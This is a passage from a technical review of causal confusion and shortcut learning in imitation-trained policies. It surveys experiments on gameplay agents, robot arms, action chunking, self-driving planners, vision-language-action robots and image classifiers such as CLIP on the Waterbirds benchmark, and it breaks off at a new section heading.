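The score measures how much a prediction depends on the images, but not whether the model uses the right part of them. Swapping the images would also change the predictions of a policy that chose its moves from the ammunition counter. The planted cues in earlier Atari experiments were also symbols on the screen, so a policy that relied on them could have scored well on this test.

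A model's confidence also affects the score. Suppose that altering a scene lowers one model's probability of firing from 70% to 30% and another's from 95% to 5%. In both models, the most likely action changes from firing to holding fire, but the divergence is 0.34 for the first and 2.65 for the second, almost eight times as large. Overfitted models tend to be overconfident, which could explain part of the continued rise.

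The large models also don't isolate the effect of depth seen in the toy task, because the 300-million-parameter model has 20 layers and the 600-million-parameter model has only nine. Their results support a benefit from size more clearly than one from depth.

### How well the gameplay models played

Yue and colleagues tested how well models played two simple games that the team had created. All the models had trained on the full dataset, and the figures are averages of three runs.

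| Model size | Seconds per lap in a hovercraft race | Hits scored minus hits taken in a shooting game |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 37 | 37 |

The largest model did best in the shooting game and tied for best in the race, but the results do not improve steadily with size. In commercial games, members of the research team who did not know which model was playing also preferred the largest one. They judged the best of three attempts at each task. None of these comparisons varied the amount of data, so they don't show whether play improved along with the causality score as the amount of data grew.

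Yue and colleagues also tested adding data. They trained a model to infer players' actions from video and used it to label about ten times as much footage from public sources. They then pretrained a 600-million-parameter policy on this footage and fine-tuned it on the original recordings. Its held-out loss was substantially lower than that of a policy trained only on the original recordings, but human judges did not significantly prefer it. In the simple games, it was faster in the race but scored lower in the shooting game. Yue and colleagues suspect that the extra footage taught it movements that looked out of place in the games they tested.

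Malyshau later tested the released 150-million-parameter version on the first level of Quake. It finished the level in none of five two-minute attempts and once stood still for more than 34 seconds (Malyshau 2026, *Cortex*). A policy that copies its own inaction would stand still like this, but the test did not establish the cause. It also covered only the smallest of the four models and very few attempts.

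Malyshau's own policy was much smaller and was trained only on the Quake part of the recordings. It got further along the level, but it did not finish in 40 attempts either. Longer training and more training examples improved its predictions on held-out data without clearly improving its play. Adding the previous action to its input made it more likely to get stuck repeating itself. Hiding that input half the time during training reduced the problem, but the policy was still no better overall than one that never received the previous action.

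Ordinary engineering faults can also make a policy that predicts well offline play badly. Yue and colleagues had this problem early in their project and traced much of it to video compression. The training images had been compressed and the live ones had not, and two programs also resized images in slightly different ways. These differences were invisible to people but changed the models' output.

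### Unlimited demonstrations

Real robot data are too scarce to show what would happen with unlimited data. Park and Levine therefore wrote programs that demonstrate simulated robot-arm tasks, such as moving blocks or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. To imitate some features of human demonstrations, the programs plan a smooth movement in advance, vary their speed and grip between attempts, and sometimes make and correct mistakes. One graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps a second, enough to supply new demonstrations throughout a policy's training.

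Even with this much data, adding the previous 24 states to the input improved the policy's predictions but could make the robot perform worse. Park and Levine leave open whether the cause is copying or greater exposure to unfamiliar situations.

Unlimited data do not rule out the second explanation, because a program's demonstrations show only the histories that the program itself produces. A policy that hesitates or misses a block creates a history that may never occur in those demonstrations, and more demonstrations from the same program would not add it. Unlimited data can therefore still leave a problem in what Spencer and colleagues called the hard regime.

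With fixed datasets, more data sometimes made performance worse. On one block-moving task, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations did slightly but significantly better than policies trained on 50,000 from the same source. On a task with a drawer and a window, 10,000 demonstrations beat 30,000. The difference persisted when Park and Levine used models four times as large, with 540 million parameters, so a lack of capacity alone is unlikely to explain it.

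Policies also often kept getting better at the task after their held-out loss had begun to rise. One possible reason is that an overfitted policy closely follows the demonstration most like its current situation. This would keep it near familiar states, where errors are less likely to accumulate. Park and Levine have only indirect evidence for this explanation. If it is right, the effect has little to do with misleading cues, and not every case in which more data hurts should be counted as causal confusion.

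Another experiment, by Park and Levine, comes closer to the mechanism behind causal confusion. They gave policies the same numerical description of the scene but changed the relative scale of the numbers, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 10 in one version and by 0.1 in another. No information was lost, training data were unlimited, and the policies' training and held-out errors were almost identical, but their success rates differed greatly.

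To find out why, they compared the policies' actions in the states the robots reached with what the demonstration program would have done there. The policies differed in these states, and their errors there predicted success better than their held-out errors did. This shows that ERM can find several policies that are equally good on the demonstrations but generalise differently. Which policy it found depended on the arbitrary choice of measurement units, and adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not remove this dependence. But the experiment did not identify which inputs the worse policies relied on, so it can't show that they were causally confused.

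Park and Levine's results on policy size are more favourable to scaling. Performance kept improving as the policies grew to about 500 million parameters, even though they received exact positions and did not have to interpret images. This agrees with the general trend in Yue and colleagues' gameplay models. On earlier simulated benchmarks, much smaller networks had been enough.

### Action chunking and delayed policies

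Many robot policies use action chunking: they predict a short series of actions and carry out several of them before processing a new observation. In Park and Levine's experiments, policies that predicted a single action from the current state failed almost completely on two tasks, even with unlimited data. Policies that predicted 25 actions at a time (half a second of movement) did well.

This is surprising, because a policy that receives observations more often has more information. It is also a reason not to blame every such failure on copying, since a policy that receives only the current state has little or no history to copy from. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested other explanations on human demonstrations. They compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at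 every step but base it on observations from several steps earlier.

A policy given an older observation can predict people's actions better than one given the current observation. In a set of 90 simulated tasks, the observation from ten steps earlier best predicted the demonstrator's present action. One reason is that people pause, as when a person opening a drawer stops briefly at the handle before pulling. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy given only the current image can't infer how long the person has been waiting. An image from before the pause better predicts when the pulling starts.

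Delay also limits the growth of errors, because the robot's earlier states have had less time to drift from the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for systems that respond smoothly and predictably to actions. If the policy's error on the demonstrations is ε and the task lasts H steps, a policy that acts on the current state can fall short of the demonstrator by an amount proportional to 2^H ε in the worst case. With chunks or delays of k steps, the shortfall is at most proportional to (k + 1)^(H/k) ε, provided that the policy predicts well over the whole chunk. For H = 20 and k = 10, 2^H is about one million and (k + 1)^(H/k) is 121.

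The table shows success rates for some of the simulated tasks, with the best chunk length and delay in each case. In the last column, the policy used a new random delay at every step.

| Task | Current observation | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
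| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay was enough in the Libero tasks but not in the Robomimic ones. Lazzati and colleagues explain the remaining gap by comparing a chunked policy to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions are usually better than any single member's. Training on chunks teaches a policy to predict each action from several earlier moments, and random delays make use of all these predictions. Random delays also matched or beat chunking in their tests on a real robot arm.

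Park and Levine found a similar pattern with their scripted demonstrations. Random delays of up to nine steps worked well, but not as well as chunking, possibly because their robots act 50 times a second. Lazzati and colleagues ran most of their tests at 15 to 20 actions a second and found that delays no longer matched chunking at 50 to 60.

Park and Levine also changed the demonstration program to make a new plan at every step, which removed its dependence on earlier decisions. This narrowed the gap between chunked and single-action policies but did not close it. Both the demonstrator's hidden plan and the accumulation of errors seem to contribute. The hidden plan is a missing variable that the history could in principle reveal, which makes it even more puzzling that adding the history can hurt.

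### When more data makes history useful

Other experiments suggest that how much a longer history harms performance depends on the amount of data and the design of the network. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 robot policies with histories of different lengths, using three amounts of data for each simulated task. On two tasks that don't require memory, pushing a T-shaped block and fitting a square nut onto a peg, long histories reduced success when data were scarce. The reduction shrank as the data grew, and on the nut task it was no longer statistically significant at the largest amount. On a simple lifting task, long histories did no harm at any amount of data.

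Performance with long histories also depended on the network design. One common design failed badly, while another that let the policy pick out information from individual past frames did much better. In a task where the robot had to return a block to its starting place, policies with long histories that managed to move the block usually remembered where it belonged. When these policies failed, it was mostly because they couldn't handle the block at all. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting, and note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion explains such failures in this type of policy.

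*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a furniture-assembly task. The scripted demonstrator sometimes paused or repeated a movement, and the scene did not show for how many steps. With 200 demonstrations, policies with long histories still did poorly if they looked at the scene after every few actions. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best policy used a history of 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions before looking again. It succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best policy that received only two frames.

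The difference is small, but in the opposite direction from Park and Levine's result with unlimited data. Network design may be part of the reason. Park and Levine mainly used a plain network that receives all its input as one list of numbers, while Zeng and colleagues used one that can attend to separate frames and has a dedicated encoder for older images. No experiment has compared these designs on Park and Levine's tasks.

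A policy can appear to track its history on demonstrations but lose track of it when it acts. In *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit code and remember how many buttons it had already pressed. An added training objective directly rewarded the policy's image encoder for representing this number. The objective improved accuracy in recovering the number on held-out demonstrations, but on the policy's own attempts that accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

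The extra objective targeted the count, which was exactly the information the task required, but the policy could apparently satisfy it with features that identified the count only in the demonstrators' smooth, successful attempts. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations covered too few of the possible histories. In the same task, longer action chunks made the policy's estimate of the count more robust. The error in that estimate grew 2.9-fold from the demonstrations to the policy's own attempts with chunks of 50 actions, and 7.2-fold with chunks of 10. Chunking may therefore reduce reliance on misleading features of the history as well as the accumulation of errors.

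### Scaling curves for success in action

Studies that measure task success usually find that more demonstrations help, often with diminishing returns. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports the most regular improvement, with the failure rate on three simulated manipulation tasks falling as a power law in the number of demonstrations, much as held-out loss does in language models. The demonstrators were scripted or trained by reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations may lack the hidden pauses and habits that make people hard to imitate.

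Even when failures fall as a power law in the amount of data, further improvement can require an impractical number of demonstrations. In *PAC-ACT* (2026), doubling the demonstrations from 800 to 1,600 raised success on a contact-heavy task from 60% to 66%, which removed 15% of the failures. If each further doubling also removed 15% of the remaining failures, ten more doublings would require about 1.6 million demonstrations and still leave a failure rate of nearly 7%. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that cloned policies in simulated driving approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

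Larger models can make better use of the same data. *OS-Wizard* (2026) trained agents to operate specialised software, using models with 4 billion, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. The larger models succeeded more often at every amount of training data. With the full dataset, increasing the model size from 4 billion to 9 billion parameters raised the success rate by 6.5 percentage points, and increasing it to 27 billion raised the rate by another 13.8. At that amount of data, the smallest model had largely stopped improving with more data, while the other two had not.

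None of these four studies tested which cues the policies used, so their curves can't separate a decline in causal confusion from better perception or better coverage. The curves are still a more relevant measure than held-out error, which can be similar for models with very different success rates. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), models for a simulated chess-playing robot arm were trained on five amounts of data. The error in their predicted movements was always between 22 and 24 millimetres, but their success rates, each measured over 1,000 trials, ranged from 8% to 48%. Choosing a model by its held-out loss would have selected one that never succeeded.

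### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

Yue and colleagues' findings and Park and Levine's are compatible, because the two studies measured different things.

| | Yue and colleagues | Park and Levine |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | People playing more than 40 games | Programs designed to move a robot arm somewhat as people do |
| Input | Screen images and past actions | Mostly numerical descriptions of the scene, with past states in some tests |
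| Data from the policy's own mistakes | Under 1% of the recordings | None |
| Largest policy | 1.2 billion parameters | About 540 million parameters |
| Main measure | Change in predictions when images are swapped | Success at the task |
| Effect of more data | Greater reliance on images, except at the smallest scale | Occasional small losses, and failures that remain with unlimited data |

A larger policy can rely more on the current scene than a smaller one and still perform worse than a policy without any history. Yue and colleagues did not compare policies with and without past actions at each scale, and Park and Levine did not measure how much their policies relied on past actions. The variety of games and the small share of corrections may also have helped the gameplay models by breaking up patterns that are constant in a narrow set of demonstrations.

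Researchers could use Park and Levine's simulator to fill both gaps. They could train policies on the current state alone, with the previous action, and with 24 past states, for a range of model sizes and amounts of data. The previous action adds only seven numbers to the input. If adding it caused most of the drop in performance, copying would be a more likely explanation than the length of the input.

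Swapping histories in the robot's own attempts would give more direct evidence. At states where a policy had gone wrong, the researchers could keep the current state and replace the history with one from a demonstration that led to a similar state. If the policy's choice followed the last action in the new history, it would be copying that action. If familiar histories brought the choice closer to the demonstration program's regardless of their last action, unfamiliar input would be the better explanation. Comparing each choice with the program's would also correct the main weakness of the gameplay score, which can't distinguish right responses to the scene from wrong ones.

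To test Kirk and Krueger's argument itself, the researchers would have to hide something that matters to the task from the policy. For example, some of the simulated drawers and windows have locks. The researchers could hide the state of each lock from the policy but not from the demonstration program, and change the share of locked drawers between training and testing. If Kirk and Krueger are right, the resulting loss of performance would remain however many demonstrations and parameters the policy had. A policy with a history might do better by pulling the drawer and detecting that it did not move, but only if it had learned to treat its own failed pull as information about the lock.

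## Driving and robot systems trained on demonstrations

Engineers who build driving and robot systems have often reported causal confusion even when nobody deliberately added a misleading cue to the training data. Their evidence is closer to practice than evidence from controlled experiments, but harder to interpret. A cloned policy that leaves the road or grasps the wrong object may have relied on a nuisance cue, accumulated small errors or met unfamiliar images, and a success rate alone is not enough to determine which. The most useful studies change one input and keep the rest of the scene the same, or check whether the policy fails in the specific way that relying on a cue would cause.

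### The car's own past path

De Haan and colleagues cited an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. All the policies had the same network architecture and received an overhead view of the scene, and some also received the car's recent path.

| | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
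| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Adding the car's past path as an input improved predictions of recorded driving, but the policy that used it drove 54% as far as the policy without it. Accumulated error is a less likely explanation than usual because the training data included disturbed driving, from which a policy can learn to recover from errors. It could still explain the shorter distance, since the policy's own mistakes can lead to paths that are not in the disturbed recordings. The two policies' ranges also overlap for interventions and collisions.

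Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) explained in *ChauffeurNet* how a car's past path can mislead a driving policy. They trained their network at the self-driving company Waymo on about 60 days of continuous driving, or nearly 30 million examples. Its input was a top-down drawing of the road, traffic lights, other vehicles and the car's own positions over the previous eight seconds. Such a network can learn to stop at a stop sign only when the past positions show that the car is already slowing down, and then it never stops when it drives by itself.

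To remedy this, they erased the past positions from half the training examples. They did this in every version of the network they compared, so their results don't show how much it helped.

With this remedy and otherwise plain imitation, the network handled stop signs, red lights and ordinary lane-following, but other problems remained. When the car started off-centre on a curve, it failed to recover in any of 20 trials, and it hit a parked car in about half of another 20. Bansal and colleagues then added artificial examples of a car returning to its path after a disturbance, along with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The final version recovered in all the off-centre trials and hit the parked car in only 10% of trials. It drove far better than the plain imitator, although it predicted recorded driving less accurately. The improvement came from showing the network situations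 that good drivers avoid, which suggests that poor coverage of such situations in the demonstrations caused most of these failures.

They also directly tested whether the final network used the right cues. They removed the stop sign from the drawn input in 20 simulated scenes and the other vehicles in 20 others. The network behaved correctly in every scene, with and without these objects. The test was easy because they could erase a stop sign from the drawing without changing anything else, which is much harder to do with camera images.

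### Cars that stop and do not restart

Bansal and colleagues had removed long stationary stretches from their recordings. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) showed that when such stretches stay in, a car that stops sometimes never moves again. They called this the inertia problem. Their policies drove in the simulator CARLA using a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command.

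The simulator recorded ten steps a second. If a car waits 20 seconds at a red light, about 200 steps show a stopped car staying stopped, and one shows it starting to move. Zero speed therefore predicts very reliably that the car won't accelerate, and a policy that relies on it will not start moving again.

Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and found that inertia caused a larger share of failures as the data grew. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The table shows timeouts from all causes for two of the policies on streets without other traffic.

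| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| New weather | 98.7% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| New town | 66.0% | 72.3% | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| New town and weather | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |

More data improved performance in the new town under familiar weather but greatly reduced it when both the town and the weather were new. Collisions became less common in the latter case, so the drop came entirely from more timeouts. Oddly, the 10-hour policy did better when both the town and the weather were new than when only the town was.

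With 100 hours of data, the policy ran 27% of red lights in the training conditions, compared with 47% with 10 hours. In the new town and weather, it ran 78%, compared with 64%. The policy trained on more data therefore got stuck more often and also ran more red lights in the new conditions. It may have failed to recognise the lights in unfamiliar images and relied on its speed instead. If so, the misleading speed cue and the unfamiliar images caused the failure together.

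All the recordings came from one town in four kinds of weather. Codevilla and colleagues blame this lack of variety for the worse results with more data, because additional hours mostly repeated the same common behaviour. That can't fully explain such reversals, since Park and Levine later found smaller ones with datasets drawn from an identical source. The effect also depended on the vision network's starting weights. Without pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, 100 hours of data gave the best overall results, though these were worse than the results from less data with pretraining. Inertia increased with the amount of data even without pretraining.

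Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encouraged the network to use visual signs of how fast the car should be moving. In the new town and weather, the success rate without traffic rose from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic it rose only from 13% to 24%, with a wide margin of error, and some cars still got stuck.

In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) tried to identify the causes of the driver's speed. They compressed each overhead image into 128 numbers and kept only the two whose past values helped to predict future speed. Their policy had over 75% fewer inertia failures and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. The collision rate matters because a policy can avoid getting stuck simply by using more throttle. The selection method assumes that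 the input includes everything that influences the driver's speed, so it does not protect against hidden confounders.

*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes another problem with policies that observe their own speed or earlier commands. Each added variable increases the number of possible input combinations, so the recordings cover them more thinly. A car may then get stuck because it meets an unfamiliar combination, even if it has not learned to stay still whenever it is stationary.

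### Reliance on the car's motion in recent driving models

Newer driving models plan a path several seconds ahead, and developers often evaluate them by comparing this path with the one a human driver took. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can do well on this comparison without camera input. The paper used nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives in which the car is going straight in 73.9% of the data. A small network that received only the car's motion and a navigation command had an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading planner that uses cameras.

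Li and colleagues then replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, and its error rose only to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed it received raised the error to 3.19 metres. The speed test is weaker evidence of confusion than it looks, because a good planner should expect a car moving at half the speed to cover about half the distance. The blank-image test is more revealing, but the average error hardly shows the harm the blank images did: planned paths hit the edge of the road 3.7% of the time, up from 2.5%.

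Researchers were still trying to correct this reliance in 2025. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes the resulting behaviour as driving by inertia instead of by sight. It attributes the problem to designs that feed the car's motion directly to the planner, and reports that processing the scene and the motion separately reduced the reliance in tests on the nuScenes dataset. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion the most significant influence on how well such models drive, and attributes it to noise in the expert's actions. Its method trains models mainly on targets derived from what the system perceives, instead of on imitating those actions. The resulting policies left their lanes less often, but cleaner training targets could improve driving even where no misleading cue was involved.

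*PlanT 2.0* (2025) tests how a car's angle affects the speed its planner chooses. An obstacle blocked the car's lane, and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to overtake. The experimenters rotated the car and recorded the planner's chosen speed. In all four scenarios, the planner switched to normal driving speed once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees. In the training data, the expert presumably turned out of the lane only when the road was clear, so the car's angle was a good sign that it was safe to go. When the planner turns the car itself, the angle no longer indicates that the road is clear. *PlanT 2.0* suggests more varied driving situations or stronger alterations of the training data as a remedy.

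Newer benchmarks make it harder to succeed using only the car's own motion, but a policy can still do well on some of them without information about current traffic. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested this on NAVSIM, which scores four seconds of simulated driving for safety, progress and comfort. The study replaced a planner's camera input with stored features from earlier drives near the same place. The stored features show the road layout but not the current traffic or the colour of the traffic lights.

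| Input to the planner | NAVSIM score (version 1) |
|---|---|
| Current camera images and car's motion | 93.7 |
| Memories of earlier drives and car's motion | 91.1 |
| Car's motion only | 72.9 |
| Car's motion only, in a simpler network | 66.4 |

The planner with memories drove more cautiously, especially where traffic was usually dense, and lost points mainly for slower progress. When it stopped at a red light or a crossing, the car was usually already braking when the test began. The result shows that NAVSIM barely penalises a planner that can't see the current traffic. It does not show that the original planner ignores its cameras, because Löwens and colleagues had retrained the planner to use memories. Its score dropped much more on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, where the planner's actions determine what it sees next.

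*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports weaknesses in Bench2Drive. A car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant five metres a second and steered towards the next point on its route scored 48.57. Under the default procedure, both driving models in the comparison scored within five points of this. The default controller can override a model's planned steering and steer towards the route instead. This hides accumulated errors and can also prevent a car from swerving around an obstacle. The override affects some models much more than others, so even a rollout score may be weak evidence of which cues a model uses.

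Much larger datasets have probably helped, but there is little evidence about which cues the models rely on. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that training on millions of hours of recordings from vehicle fleets produced appropriate responses, without explicit programming, to emergency vehicles, construction zones and unusual pedestrian behaviour. These responses suggest better coverage of rare events, but showing whether the models have stopped relying on the vehicle's own speed would require tests like those with rotated cars or blank images. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) proposes a measure of causal reliance for this purpose.

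### Robots that follow the camera view instead of the instruction

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers hope training them on many robots and tasks will produce general-purpose policies. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes from many separate projects. Each project had its own rooms, cameras and tasks, so the appearance of a scene can reveal which task the robot is likely to perform.

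In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently went for a Coke can instead, as in a task from a different part of the collection. Accumulated error is unlikely to explain this, since movement errors do not normally add up to a different recorded task.

Their theory measures how much an irrelevant feature v, such as the camera view, reveals about a relevant one u, such as the object the robot should move. Suppose the data consist of two equally large parts that share no views or objects, and that within each part the view is independent of the object. Then

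2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where I is the information that u and v share, H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and C is the total variety of views and objects within the two parts. If each part has one view and one object, C = 0 and the measure is 1, so the view completely determines the object. If each part has four equally common views and four equally common objects, C = 8 and the measure falls to one third.

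The shared information is still one bit in both cases, because the view always shows which part of the data an example came from. More variety within the parts makes this bit a smaller share of what the model has to learn, but only overlap between the parts can remove it.

Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with π0, a vision-language-action model pretrained on large robot datasets. They fine-tuned it on two objects, each filmed from a different camera position, then swapped the positions. The score for following the camera view is based on human judgement, and lower is better.

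| Fine-tuning data | Following the camera view | Success in new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one view each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both views | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images of each scene from the other view | 0.15 | 55% |

This experiment separates causal confusion from alternative explanations better than most. The robot had seen both views and both instructions in training, and only their combination was new. When it failed, it often carried out the task that the demonstrations had paired with that camera view. The demonstrations with the third object were enough to stop the robot from choosing its task by camera view, even though they did not include the missing combinations.

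Xing and colleagues' result shows that extensive pretraining did not prevent π0 from learning the misleading link in its fine-tuning data. But they built that link into the data themselves, so the result does not show how common such links are in ordinary robot data. They also did not identify which cues the policies trained on the full collection used.

The type of variety also matters. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from two to ten but gave every task its own view. A smaller model's success rate on new combinations of task and view fell to zero, because each view identified a single task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) likewise concludes that more data helps only if it contains the relevant variation. These failures don't involve the hidden confounders in Kirk and Krueger's argument, because the instruction and the object are both in the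 input. Offline data can correct them, and a modest amount may be enough if it breaks the misleading correlation.

Changing the training method may also help. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains a policy's internal representation to depend less on how the scene looks. When the camera, lighting, background or sensor noise changed, the policy's success rate fell substantially less than that of comparable policies. These tests alter the images in many ways at once, so some of the gain may be general robustness to unfamiliar images.

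### Policies that also sense their own position

Robots can measure the position of their own joints and gripper, which should help them move precisely, but results have been inconsistent. The developers of Octo, a generalist robot policy, found that adding these readings generally made it worse, and they suspected causal confusion. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) investigated why such readings can make policies worse, using the gripper's position, angle and opening.

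Across eight simulated tasks, policies given only camera images succeeded in 72.6% of attempts on average, while policies that also received the readings succeeded in 62.8%. On real robots, the image-only policies succeeded in 76 of 120 attempts, and the policies with readings succeeded in 52 of 120. The gripper always started in the same place while the objects moved between attempts, so a policy that relied too much on the readings would tend to reach for the wrong spot.

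Lu and colleagues also placed the objects in positions outside the training distribution. The table shows success rates before and after this change. The last column gives the results for their own training method.

| Task | Images only | Images and readings | Images and readings, adjusted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 83% → 78% | 75% → 62% | 94% → 88% |
| Bin-picking | 63% → 59% | 49% → 32% | 70% → 67% |
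| Stacking | 66% → 63% | 55% → 49% | 78% → 72% |
| Threading | 44% → 32% | 33% → 28% | 53% → 49% |

With ordinary training, the readings made the policy more sensitive to the change in three of the four tasks. Threading was the exception, although the policy with readings still succeeded less often there.

To find out when the readings did harm, Lu and colleagues let the images-only policy perform the assembly task but handed control to the other policy for ten steps. The switch made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but success fell noticeably when the robot had to locate the base or fit the parts together. Errors had little time to accumulate in ten steps, and both policies received the same observations at the moment of the switch. The test shows that the weakness occurs at moments that require vision, though it doesn't show directly which input the policy used.

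Lu and colleagues attribute the problem to the order in which the network learns. It learns to use the readings first because they are simple numbers that quickly reduce the loss, while the relevant changes in the image may affect only a few pixels. This leaves little error to drive the learning of visual features. Their method estimates the probability ρ that the robot is switching between movements and scales the updates to the part of the network that handles the readings in proportion to 1 − ρ. This slows learning from the readings when vision matters most.

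The adjusted policies succeeded in 80.7% of attempts in the eight simulated tasks and in 99 of 120 attempts on real robots, so the readings were useful once the network had also learned to use visual input. Policies trained with the readings hidden at random, much as Bansal and colleagues hid the past path, averaged 73.3%, about the same as policies trained without them.

The adjusted training also reached a lower final loss, whereas in Wen and colleagues' copycat experiments the better policies predicted the expert's actions less accurately. The lower loss suggests that ordinary training had stopped at a solution that was worse even by its own objective. Some reliance on a misleading input may therefore result from poor optimisation, which better training could correct without new data.

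Removing long histories involves a similar tradeoff, because it prevents copying but also removes the robot's memory. The network design that did better in Agarwal and colleagues' tests keeps that memory by letting the policy pick out individual past frames. Reinforcement learning can also help by training the policy on histories that result from the robot's own mistakes.

Pretraining on a broad range of robot data did not remove the problem with position readings. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Octo on four simulated tasks, it succeeded in an average of 83% of attempts with images alone and 73% with images and position readings. With the adjusted training, it reached 90%.

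## Image and language models trained on web data

Robot and driving datasets are narrow compared with the web. A correlation that holds throughout one laboratory's recordings may have thousands of exceptions among billions of web pages, so broader data might remove misleading cues even where more demonstrations of the same kind would not. Results from image models support this only partly, since the models cope with a misleading background when the web contains plenty of counterexamples but often fail when it does not. Text has a further advantage over driving logs because it includes descriptions of experiments and of what causes what.

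### Birds on the wrong background

The standard image test is Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. Its makers cut the birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of lakes, oceans or forests, as *ExMap* (2024) describes. Most birds in the training set are where one would expect them. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give these counts:

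| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of these images correctly, but it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Average accuracy doesn't show this failure, so researchers also report a model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background, called worst-group accuracy, which is zero for the background rule.

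Roder and Schweighofer trained a standard image network on this set with ERM. It classified 93.6% of test images correctly, but only 74.9% in its worst group. When they removed the 240 exceptions, one in 20 of the training images, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%. Retraining only the last layer, with the groups balanced, gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, so ordinary training does not use all the information in such data. The bird is visible in every picture, so better data can fix this problem.

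Roder and Schweighofer also tested models trained on web data. CLIP, which learns to match web images with their captions, can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the name of each class. The table compares CLIP's results on the birds with its results on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the version shown, each breed appears against two backgrounds in training, and the test swaps the backgrounds between breeds.

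| Worst-group accuracy | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the dataset, without exceptions | 33.4% | 51.3% |
| CLIP, trained on about two billion web images | 31.5% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 70.6% | 73.8% |

Roder and Schweighofer attribute the good results on dogs to the web data, which has many pictures of dogs and no strong link between breed and background. Gulls and ducks, by contrast, mostly appear near water. Training on broad web data seems to help where the data includes exceptions to patterns like this one.

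CLIP's training task may be another reason for its trouble with birds. A caption describes a whole picture, so water in the background is good evidence for a caption containing "water", including one that says "waterbird". The background becomes a nuisance cue only when someone uses the model to classify the bird. Results also vary a lot between versions of CLIP and ways of testing it. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. The gap is still 18 points, but accuracy on its worst group was far higher than 31.5%.

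Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, did much better on the birds when instructed to ignore the background. Without that instruction, its performance dropped significantly. The model could evidently separate the bird from its surroundings but did not reliably do so by default.

### Bigger models or more images

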